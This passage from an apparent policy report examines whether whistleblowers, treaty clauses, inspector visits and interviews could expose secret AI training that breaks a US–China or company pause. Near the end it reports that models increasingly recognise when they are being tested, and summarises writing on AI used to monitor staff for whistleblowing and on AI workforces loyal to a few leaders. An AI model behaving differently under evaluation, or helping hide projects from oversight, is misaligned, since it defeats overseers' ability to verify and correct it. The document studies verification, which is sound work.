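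His main argument is that no private company can stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model that could decide a war. Protecting it would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material and less freedom to leave. He also argues that elected governments, courts and a military chain of command are better checks on such power than a chief executive or a company's board.

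The same measures would make it harder to expose violations of a pause on AI development. If they cut each researcher's yearly chance of speaking out from 1 in 100 to 1 in 8,400, a rough estimate of the Soviet rate, a disclosure within a year would go from very likely to very unlikely.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that centralising the development of AGI (AI that can match people at most mental work) is probably harmful, though this conclusion is very uncertain. With several projects, rivals have the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's misconduct. A single project would remove this outside scrutiny and tie the developers more closely to the government. Lawmakers could add oversight, but a powerful project might later ignore it.

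Forethought also doubts that centralising would prevent theft. One project could spend more on security and would have fewer systems to defend, but it would attract more determined attacks. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves. A central project might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause, but leaders who had justified the project as a race might find pausing politically hard.

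The researchers' remaining rights would depend on their employer. If they became ordinary civil servants, the Whistleblower Protection Act could protect them even if they told the press about an unclassified danger. SB 53 does not give company staff that protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about planned cuts to security on flights, because only a regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. But officials would almost certainly classify the important parts of a central AI project, and the Act does not protect public disclosures of classified information.

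### Would openness disappear when it mattered most?

If Aschenbrenner is right, insiders at companies could help police a pause only until AI became powerful enough to decide a war. The government would then take over the research and end the openness that made companies easier to watch. The spread of classified contracts fits this prediction. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (2026) describes private cooperation between officials and companies, which also fits.

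The takeover itself has been slower to arrive. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used its emergency production powers for such a project. This is weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction because his deadline has not passed.

Governments may also not need to control the whole industry. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AI may be more like a general input to thousands of products than a single weapon. The military could then keep its own uses secret while companies kept selling the technology. A complete takeover would also risk losing the many AI researchers who are foreign citizens, since they normally cannot hold an American security clearance.

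Politics could push towards or away from state control of AI companies. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central management, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacks the federal government for taking ownership stakes in private companies. On the left, Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for nationalising AI companies because he considers them dangerous. Public ownership need not mean secrecy, since a nationalised company could in principle publish more than a private one.

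A pause would weaken the case for secrecy if both governments wanted it to last, because each would gain by showing the other that it was complying. A government that wants to cheat is the greater danger, because it could move one training run into a classified contract without nationalising the company or changing its public business.

Such a project would be harder to hide than one at a military base, because colleagues without clearances might notice missing chips or researchers. Suppose 20 cleared staff each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of speaking in a year, and 50 uncleared colleagues who work out what is happening each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of disclosure that year would be 0.2% with the cleared staff alone, but about 5% with the whole group. To keep uncleared colleagues from noticing, the government could move the project to a separate site, but it would then have to explain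 why the company's researchers were leaving.

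## Could a treaty protect whistleblowers inside state programs?

A treaty could give insiders a legal right to tell foreign inspectors about a secret project, and several proposals for AI agreements would do this. The idea is about as old as nuclear weapons, but no arms control treaty appears to have adopted it.

### Inspection by the people

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a Princeton University workshop report, traces the idea to the physicist Leo Szilard. He argued in 1946 that citizens, including scientists, could help check whether their own country was keeping to nuclear limits. The engineer Seymour Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) covered "inspection by the people" alongside technical methods such as radiation monitoring.

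The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted changes to the UN Charter that would require anyone who knew of a violation to report it to a UN inspection service. Their draft barred governments from punishing informants, and the UN would arrange rewards for them and asylum for them and their families. Lewis Bohn, an arms control researcher, wanted every government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors. Szilard suggested that the accused government pay the informant $1 million, tax-free, and get it back if the report proved wrong.

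These proposals lost support as the Cold War intensified. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944, revived them in *Societal Verification* (1993) for a future treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. By "societal verification" he meant having the community, as well as instruments, check compliance with a treaty. He thought that catching 90–95% of violations was good enough for other weapons, but that a nuclear ban needed almost 100%, because even a few hidden bombs would let a state blackmail the others. He therefore proposed that every member country's law give citizens both the right and the duty to report violations.

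Rotblat cites a 1958 poll in six democracies in which clear majorities wanted to make it a duty to report secret attempts to build nuclear weapons, and at least half of respondents said they would do so themselves. Among scientists and engineers, 84% were willing, compared with 69% of everyone else. But answering a poll carries no risk, and many people who say they would report their government probably would not. If 20 people knew about a breach and each had a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be about one in a million, yet the Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret for 14 years.

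In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) urged negotiators of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to include a "Rotblat clause", requiring member countries to pass laws that obliged citizens to report forbidden work and protected those who did. The negotiators did not agree to it, even though no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks. The United States and China would have much more to hide in negotiations over AI.

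Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would protect an informant from her own government. The nearest rule in force is in a human rights treaty, the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, which forbids governments from punishing anyone for giving information, "whether true or false", to the protocol's international inspectors. Neither the United States nor China has joined it.

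### Visits to a secured building

A right to report is useless to someone who cannot reach the inspectors unobserved. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that developers regularly send staff to a nearby building that the other side's inspectors control. Their plan has several parts, each of which counters a different threat:

| Measure | Threat it counters |
|---|---|
| Many relevant employees visit in person, as a matter of routine | Cameras, blocked messages and computers with hidden backdoors |
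| Every visit lasts equally long | Managers identifying the people who stayed to talk |
| Inspectors compare the staff list with publications, social media and normal team sizes, and test whether visitors know their supposed jobs | Impostors and missing names |
| Each visitor reads the declarations that concern her own work, on a screen that nobody else can see | Compartmentalisation and intimidation |
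| Inspectors take a digital fingerprint of those declarations, which would change if anyone altered them | A developer showing its staff one declaration and the inspectors another |
| Visitors may describe a violation in general terms and say where to look, but may not hand over models, data or code | Theft of technical secrets |
| Both sides agree in advance what inspectors may ask | Inspectors pressing staff for secrets |

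Suppose an engineer kept a cluster running throughout March, but the declaration lists it as shut for repairs that month. She can report the mismatch even if she doesn't know what the cluster was training.

The developer would load the declarations onto an ordinary personal computer. A representative of each side would watch the visitor use it but would not be able to see the screen or keyboard. This would assure the inspectors that she had read the declarations, and the developer that the inspectors had not.

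Sending everyone would be impractical at the largest suppliers. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so Baker and colleagues would send mainly the most relevant staff and let others use anonymous internet tools. Some important groups are small enough to cover almost completely. A state would probably need hardware security specialists to defeat monitoring equipment, and one academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

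Visits make it easier for researchers to speak, but may not make them much more willing to do so. Suppose 20 of a country's 5,000 AI researchers are working on a secret project, and each year inspectors invite 500 of the 5,000, chosen at random, to visit. The chance that at least one of the 20 visits that year is 88%. But if each visitor who knew the secret had a 1 in 100 chance of revealing it, the chance of a disclosure that year would be 2%. Inviting all 5,000 would raise it to 18%.

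Baker and colleagues propose encouraging insiders to report through training, hiring practices and public statements by political leaders that reporting is legitimate. They also suggest offering asylum and financial rewards, with the money paid only after a report is independently confirmed, to discourage invented reports. They admit that these incentives might not overcome a government's determined effort to build loyalty and limit what each person knows.

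### Interviews

Inspectors could also question people who don't want to reveal anything. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed seeking evidence of violations from the people who knew about them, in addition to physical inspection. In an AI project, inspectors might separately ask several engineers what a cluster was used for last month and compare their answers. Staff can rehearse a false story, but they have to keep it consistent when asked questions they did not expect. Better lie detectors would help, though Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

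*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends interviewing staff in neutral settings, with guarantees of their safety, and rates this as highly feasible within a year. The more cautious draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the United States and China interview each other's researchers but allows the home state to oversee the conversation. An official in the room could prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but few people would confess to a breach with that official present. The draft also provides for American and Chinese auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI labs, where staff would see them every day.

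Iraq shows how hard private interviews are to arrange. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqis without government observers, and to take them and their families abroad to do it. By early March 2003, inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Iraq no longer had the weapons the inspectors were looking for, which suggests that frightened employees may refuse interviews even when they have nothing to report.

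### What the draft treaty promises

Article X of the draft treaty protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It covers officials, employees, contractors, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who help or are at risk. Governments may not prosecute, imprison, threaten or dismiss them, or restrict their movement. Any contract that forbids such a report is void. Member states must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

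Punishing a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. The Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, make the offending country give up AI chips or call for sanctions. But if the Council decided by consensus, as it does on challenge inspections, the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself.

The draft could also put insiders in danger. It lets people report anonymously to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates inspections, and tells that agency to protect their identities. But the same article requires the agency to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret site in China, her government would apparently receive the report, and the details might identify her among 20 colleagues even without her name. She could instead report directly to the American government, because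 the draft protects reports to any member state. A simpler fix would be to withhold a report from the accused country until inspectors arrive.

### How a state might defeat these protections

A government that chooses researchers who would never talk could still be exposed if its project also has to evade sensors, because every technician who tampers with a chip or a power meter becomes another possible witness. The risk of exposure is lower for a small project that runs on hardware nobody monitors.

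The government could also leave the secret team off the staff list. Rotblat suggested that scientists keep a register of their colleagues and look for unexplained job changes or gaps in publication. This can work, as it did in 1942 when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The method is less promising for AI researchers at companies that already publish little. Sending impostors in place of the real team is riskier for the government, because each impostor knows about the deception and could reveal it in the building.

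Threats against relatives are harder to counter. Offering asylum to families helps only if they can leave, and China already restricts travel by some AI staff and reportedly by their spouses and children. The United States has admitted people with valuable secrets before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, including immediate family, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. It would be easy to find places for a few AI whistleblowers and their families, although Scher and colleagues think refugee law may need an amendment to cover AI whistleblowers clearly. If a whistleblower's family cannot leave, a routine visit that never reveals her as the source would help her more than asylum.

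The host government may reasonably fear that foreign intelligence officers will use private meetings to recruit spies. Baker and colleagues answer that the two sides can agree on the questions, and that employees can tell their government if an inspector presses them for more. But this safeguard also gives the government a reason to question everyone who returns from a meeting, and a whistleblower would then have to lie to her own security service. A fairer rule might let employees complain about inspectors but forbid officials from asking what employees told them.

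Visits could also leak model secrets. A ban on carrying files out stops the theft of a model's weights, but a researcher could explain an important training method in a few sentences. Inspectors could reduce this risk by limiting visitors to a form with fixed answers to questions such as whether a declaration is false and which site to inspect, but the form would leave out details that might make the report convincing.

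False reports are another danger. Rotblat warned that a government planning to cheat might send hoaxes to discredit the system. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, so a large number of false reports could use them up. Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports and punished deliberate lies. But ignoring anonymous reports would exclude the people most at risk, so it seems better to accept anonymous tips and require details that inspectors can check.

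### Changing the law at home

A treaty right to report gives little protection if national law makes the same report a crime. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaties do not bind American courts until Congress passes a law implementing them. An American official who relied on the treaty alone could therefore face prosecution under the Espionage Act for telling Chinese inspectors about a secret training run.

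Congress could solve much of this by making it legal to tell the treaty's inspectors four facts about a project: that it exists, where it is, how much computing power it uses and who ordered its concealment. Technical methods would stay secret. The exemption would have to apply to laws against helping foreign governments as well as laws against leaks. Congress would also need to extend trade-secret immunity, which now covers only reports to American officials, to cover reports to the inspectors, and stop agencies from withdrawing a whistleblower's security clearance. German law is a partial model because it has an exception for secret breaches of arms limits, but it can still punish someone who tells a foreign power directly.

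China would have to exempt whistleblowers' reports of secret AI projects from its laws on state secrets, intelligence and espionage, and allow whistleblowers to travel. It would also have to replace citizens' duty to report leaks, because Rotblat's proposal would require citizens to report the secret project instead.

Treaties sometimes require changes to criminal law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges every member to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the convention forbids. That rule gives governments more power over their citizens, whereas a whistleblower clause would give citizens a right to act against their government's wishes. Courts that the ruling party controls might not enforce such a right, and even an independent court could fail to notice that a whistleblower was being prosecuted for an invented offence. Routine visits to inspectors would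 offer a modest check, because the inspectors could ask why a regular visitor had stopped coming.

### What a rival could accept

Wasil and colleagues are only partly right to class whistleblowers among "national technical means", the methods that one country can use without the other's permission. Any government can open a reporting channel, pay rewards and offer asylum. But Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state could block its employees from making contact, and their remedy, regular in-person interviews, needs that state's cooperation.

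The precedent also comes from a much easier setting. Three whistleblowers received a total of $83 million for helping the SEC take action against Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million, but they were informing their own government about a company. Someone who took a foreign government's money to expose her own state could spend her life in prison.

The measures differ in how far they depend on the suspected state:

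| Measure | Needs the state's consent? | Would a rival plausibly accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reporting channels, rewards and asylum | No, but the insider must reach them | It would probably object and punish people who used them |
| Tracking publications and job changes; espionage | No | It would expect both and try to hide from them |
| Interviews with a home-state observer | Yes | Fairly plausible at declared civilian sites |
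| Private visits to a secured building | Yes | Plausible for some civilian staff, if both sides accept equal visits; unlikely for military and intelligence staff |
| Legal immunity for reporting a short list of facts | Yes | Possible in the United States, less likely in China |
| Freedom for staff and their families to leave | Yes | Unlikely in China |

Baker and colleagues hope that governments will see a formal whistleblower program as more legitimate than spying. This hope is reasonable because each government would know the rules and could send its own inspectors to the other country. But American and Chinese intelligence agencies would probably be equally firm in resisting private meetings between their own staff and the other country's inspectors.

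The two governments might therefore agree to visits for staff at declared civilian data centres and exclude military sites. This would make declared clusters harder to misuse, but a government could still cheat by moving the work to a military site, where only the measures that do not need its consent would remain. Baker and colleagues note that international nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An insider in a secret military AI project would probably still be most likely to find a hearing with a foreign intelligence service, and her own country's law would still treat her as a spy for speaking to it.

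## How much easier are company pauses to police?

Insiders help to enforce a pause if the prospect of exposure persuades a developer not to break it. The condition is the same for a company and a state. Defecting is a bad bet when

E × R × C > G, where

- E is the chance that someone exposes the breach before the developer finishes;
- R is the chance that an authority with power over the developer then acts;
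- C is what that action costs the developer, including fines or sanctions, lost business and the loss of the model;
- G is what the developer gains by defecting instead of keeping to the pause.

The inspection rule that Parshall uses is the special case in which every exposure brings a response and the developer loses the model and incurs the penalty. Late exposure does not count towards E, because a developer can copy a finished model.

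### A six-month example

Suppose a company and a state each spend six months secretly training a forbidden model, and 300 people in each project know enough to recognise the breach. Suppose also that each company insider has a 1% chance a year of disclosing the breach, and each state insider a 0.01% chance. If every disclosure exposes the project, the leak formula puts the chance of exposure before training ends at 78% for the company and 1.5% for the state.

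The table varies the headcount and adds the other terms. It assumes that authorities act on 80% of exposed company breaches and 50% of exposed state breaches.

| Project | Informed staff | Chance of exposure in six months | Cost of the response needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 300 | 78% | 1.6 times the gain |
| Company that confines the secret | 30 | 14% | 9 times the gain |
| State | 300 | 1.5% | 134 times the gain |
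| State that needs more people | 3,000 | 14% | 14 times the gain |

All the inputs are hypothetical. The state's leak rate is close to the rough estimate for the Soviet biological weapons program, but the company's rate may be too high. At 1 in 650 per year, the rate suggested by corporate fraud, the company with 300 informed staff would have a 21% chance of exposure.

The number of insiders matters about as much as their willingness to speak. A company that tells 30 people is no more likely to be exposed than a state that tells 3,000, even though each company insider is a hundred times more likely to talk. Legal protection would have to work extremely well to make up for a small team. If it doubled each person's chance of speaking to 2% a year, the 30-person project's chance of exposure would rise from 14% to 26%, about the same as if the company had told 30 more people. To bring it back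 to 78%, each person's yearly chance of speaking would have to be nearly 10%.

Rules that force a company to involve more people could therefore be as useful as rules that protect them. Scher suggests requiring five or more employees from different divisions to regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. A cheating company would have to bring these employees into the deception or risk their discovering it. Scher thinks a highly competent cheat could still get around the requirement.

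Slow enforcement also makes company pauses harder to police. If a regulator needs three months to check a report and stop the work, only disclosures in the first three months are useful. The chance of such a disclosure falls to 53% for the company with 300 informed staff and 7% for the company with 30.

### Why companies should be easier

A company insider has less to lose than an official because she seldom risks prison. She can also look for work at another AI company or a nonprofit, while an intelligence officer who loses his clearance can't simply move to another agency. Changing jobs may still be hard for her. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, with serious social consequences for people who speak out.

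Courts and journalists can also follow up a report about a company. OpenAI apologised soon after the press revealed its exit agreements, though Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the damage had already been done. A judge can order a company to hand over its logs, but a government can often keep the evidence out of court by invoking the state secrets privilege.

Scher distinguishes covert state projects, which may have very good security and be unknown to inspectors, from companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are known and generally obey the law. For companies, he mainly recommends automated checks of code and computing jobs. If he is right, companies are easier to police partly because inspectors would depend less on insiders.

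A company also depends on staff and investors, who can refuse to cooperate. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level as these people withdrew. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement. But a government that secretly wanted the research could pay for it and promise the staff immunity.

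### How a company could lose this advantage

Automation could let a company keep its secret among very few people. A 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, considers how a company might hide that AI systems had taken over its research and were improving extremely fast. A few scientists would direct thousands of AI workers. The company would move its other researchers to unrelated teams, since a wave of departures would look suspicious. It would also use AI to monitor staff computers for whistleblowing attempts and to keep the most likely whistleblowers off the project.

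The post describes such a secret effort as somewhat unlikely but plausible. It might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and investors who provided that much would want to know what they were buying. But the company could keep selling weaker models to pay for the work, and its data centres would look the same from outside. One commenter was more optimistic about enforcement, arguing that if only one or two companies could attempt this, governments would need to watch only those.

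Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone and restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few people. The paper is about seizures of power, but the same arrangement would help hide a broken pause. If only five people knew, each with a 1% yearly chance of speaking, the chance of exposure in six months would be 2.5%, not far above the chance for the state project with 300 people.

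Those few people might also be very well paid. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the fine, and suggest a higher share than the SEC's 10–30%. But 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, less than a fifth of what Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI shares were worth. Legislators would have to raise the fine as well as the share, because a reward larger than the fine would let a company and an employee break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

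R depends heavily on the type of pause, because officials may lack the power to stop a company that has broken only a voluntary promise. If the chance of a response fell from 80% to 10%, the loss from a response would have to be about 13 times the gain to deter the company with 300 informed staff. That ratio is almost as high as the one for the state with 3,000.

Officials may also fail to understand what an insider tells them. The forum post warns that people could dismiss a claim such as "our AI is capable of massively speeding up research" as hype. Testing the model might not settle the matter. Scher points out that researchers have no strong basis for predicting how much a given amount of computing or research should improve a model, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. An unexpectedly capable model would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that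 forbidden training had taken place.

### Are states really so hard to watch?

Some researchers think that even a state's attempt to cheat would probably fail. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a call for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that could spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade. In the scenario, a covert Chinese project has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win.

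This estimate relies mostly on finding chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the huge power demands of large data centres. If the same share applied to the world's current stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 300,000 would be missing. That is enough for a serious project, but one with far less computing power than the legal AI industry. The state is deterred because a small secret project would gain little, even if its staff never talked.

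A reader of the group's blog objected that China would benefit from joining and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. This is a good reason to expect dishonest governments to sign, but a weaker reason to expect them to cheat afterwards, since China would get the same slowdown by complying and could lose it if caught cheating.

Governments could also make their own programs more open to dissent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes protected channels for staff, formal ways to disagree and stronger whistleblower protection. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of experts with legal authority from Congress could block the training of a new model. These measures would help if a project's managers were hiding a breach from the government. A government that had ordered the breach would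 probably reject or ignore them.

A state may also struggle to staff a project with loyal people. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that the Manhattan Project could not be choosy about talent, and that several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies. The project's leaders cared more about avoiding oversight by American politicians than about preventing espionage. A hurried AI project would have similar trouble turning away scarce experts, unless AI systems could do the experts' work.

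### What rival spies add

Foreign intelligence services narrow the gap between companies and states in how likely a secret project is to be discovered. Suppose a rival's spies have a 30% chance of discovering either project within six months, independently of any whistleblower. The chance that someone discovers the state project with 300 informed staff then rises from 1.5% to 31%, while the chance for the company rises from 78% to 84%. This reduces the company's chance of discovery from about 50 times the state's to less than three times.

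Spies may find companies easier to penetrate. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) criticises Silicon Valley developers' "move fast and break things" attitude. It also warns that a national project built from existing supplies could contain hidden Chinese tools for spying and sabotage deep inside its data centres.

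The weaknesses that would let China steal an American model would also help it discover that an American company had broken a pause. But China could not raid or fine the company, so it could only complain to the American government, which might be protecting the company. Exposure by foreign spies therefore raises E more than it raises R.

Human sources may become more valuable as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make electronic spying cheap but flood the world with disinformation, and may make electronic communications less secure. These changes increase the need for people who can say what is true. AI could also help a state's security service predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their sources, which would make those sources harder to reach.

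The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumes that the United States and China will each keep doing their own checks. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States, because each wants to catch the other. Relying on them would fail if both were cheating and neither wanted the agreement to end. A government that discovers cheating may also keep it secret to protect its source.

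### Turning a tip into evidence

Investigators can use a report when it leads them to evidence they can check without trusting the whistleblower. Commenters on the forum post suggested that a whistleblower would need the model's research output, logs of it working by itself, or a large amount of internal correspondence. An insider who cannot safely take such material could tell a regulator which records to demand.

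Investigators could compare those records with others. Researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, so Scher expects forbidden research to leave a paper trail that investigators could uncover with a search warrant. If an engineer reports that a cluster trained a model in March, the cluster's power use and job logs, and staff messages from that month, should match her account. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares construction visible from space with the dates that companies announce, and inspectors could do the same for a building an insider named.

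Compute data can support a tip but has large gaps. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million chips to China but has not traced them to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten add that hundreds of thousands or more worldwide have no known owner at all. Whistleblowers might help to find these chips, but smaller hidden sites employ fewer people and use less power, which makes both tips and sensors less useful.

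Users of rented chips are also hard to identify. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who train AI models, much as banks do, but Lawfare describes the effort as effectively dead. If an insider said that her employer was training a forbidden model on chips rented under another name, the cloud company might not know who its customer really was.

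Companies are much easier to inspect than foreign states. Parshall notes that the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a similar effort to find hidden chips domestically is realistic. Even without a tip, raising the chance of finding a hidden project from 95% to 99% would take only about 1.4 times as many inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, with no right of refusal, but Scher points out that no member has ever done so.

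The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check developers' claims, alongside audits, software and hardware. It warns that governments may resist verification because even a data centre's location or computing capacity can reveal strategic secrets.

### The cost of false alarms

Many tips will be wrong or impossible to confirm. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. The other tips were not necessarily false, since a true report may not lead to a fine and rewards often come years later. Critics say the 30 to 50 people who sort the tips are far too few. Even 50 people would each have to assess about 500 tips a year, and a report of a six-month training run could wait in the queue until the run was over.

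Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in stages:

1. Ask the developer to explain.
2. Investigate the suspicious site, activity or group of employees more closely.
3. Use more intrusive methods, and in the extreme read the developer's code.
4. In an emergency, demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips.

They add that governments could impose part of a penalty when the evidence remains uncertain, so that a developer could not hide one large breach among many ambiguous ones.

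Switching off the chips would stop a breach on declared hardware, but an honest company that had to shut down 100,000 chips for 30 days by mistake would lose $144 million of computing time, at $2 per chip per hour. A state might refuse to shut down a military cluster whether or not it was cheating, to prevent a rival from disabling its systems with an accusation.

False alarms also weaken deterrence directly. Beri and Baker, drawing on work by the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati, explain that a developer has less reason to comply if it expects punishment anyway. Write F for the chance that a false report brings the same response against a developer that is keeping the pause. The condition then becomes

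(E − F) × R × C > G.

If F is 1%, deterrence barely weakens for the company with 300 informed staff, because cheating still raises its risk of punishment by 77 percentage points instead of 78. For the state with 300 informed staff, the increase falls from 1.5 points to 0.5, which removes two-thirds of the deterrent. Governments therefore need especially good evidence before they punish a state on an insider's word.

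A dishonest developer might even welcome false alarms. One commenter on the forum post suggested that a company could regularly plant fake leaks about dramatic breakthroughs so that nobody would believe a real one.
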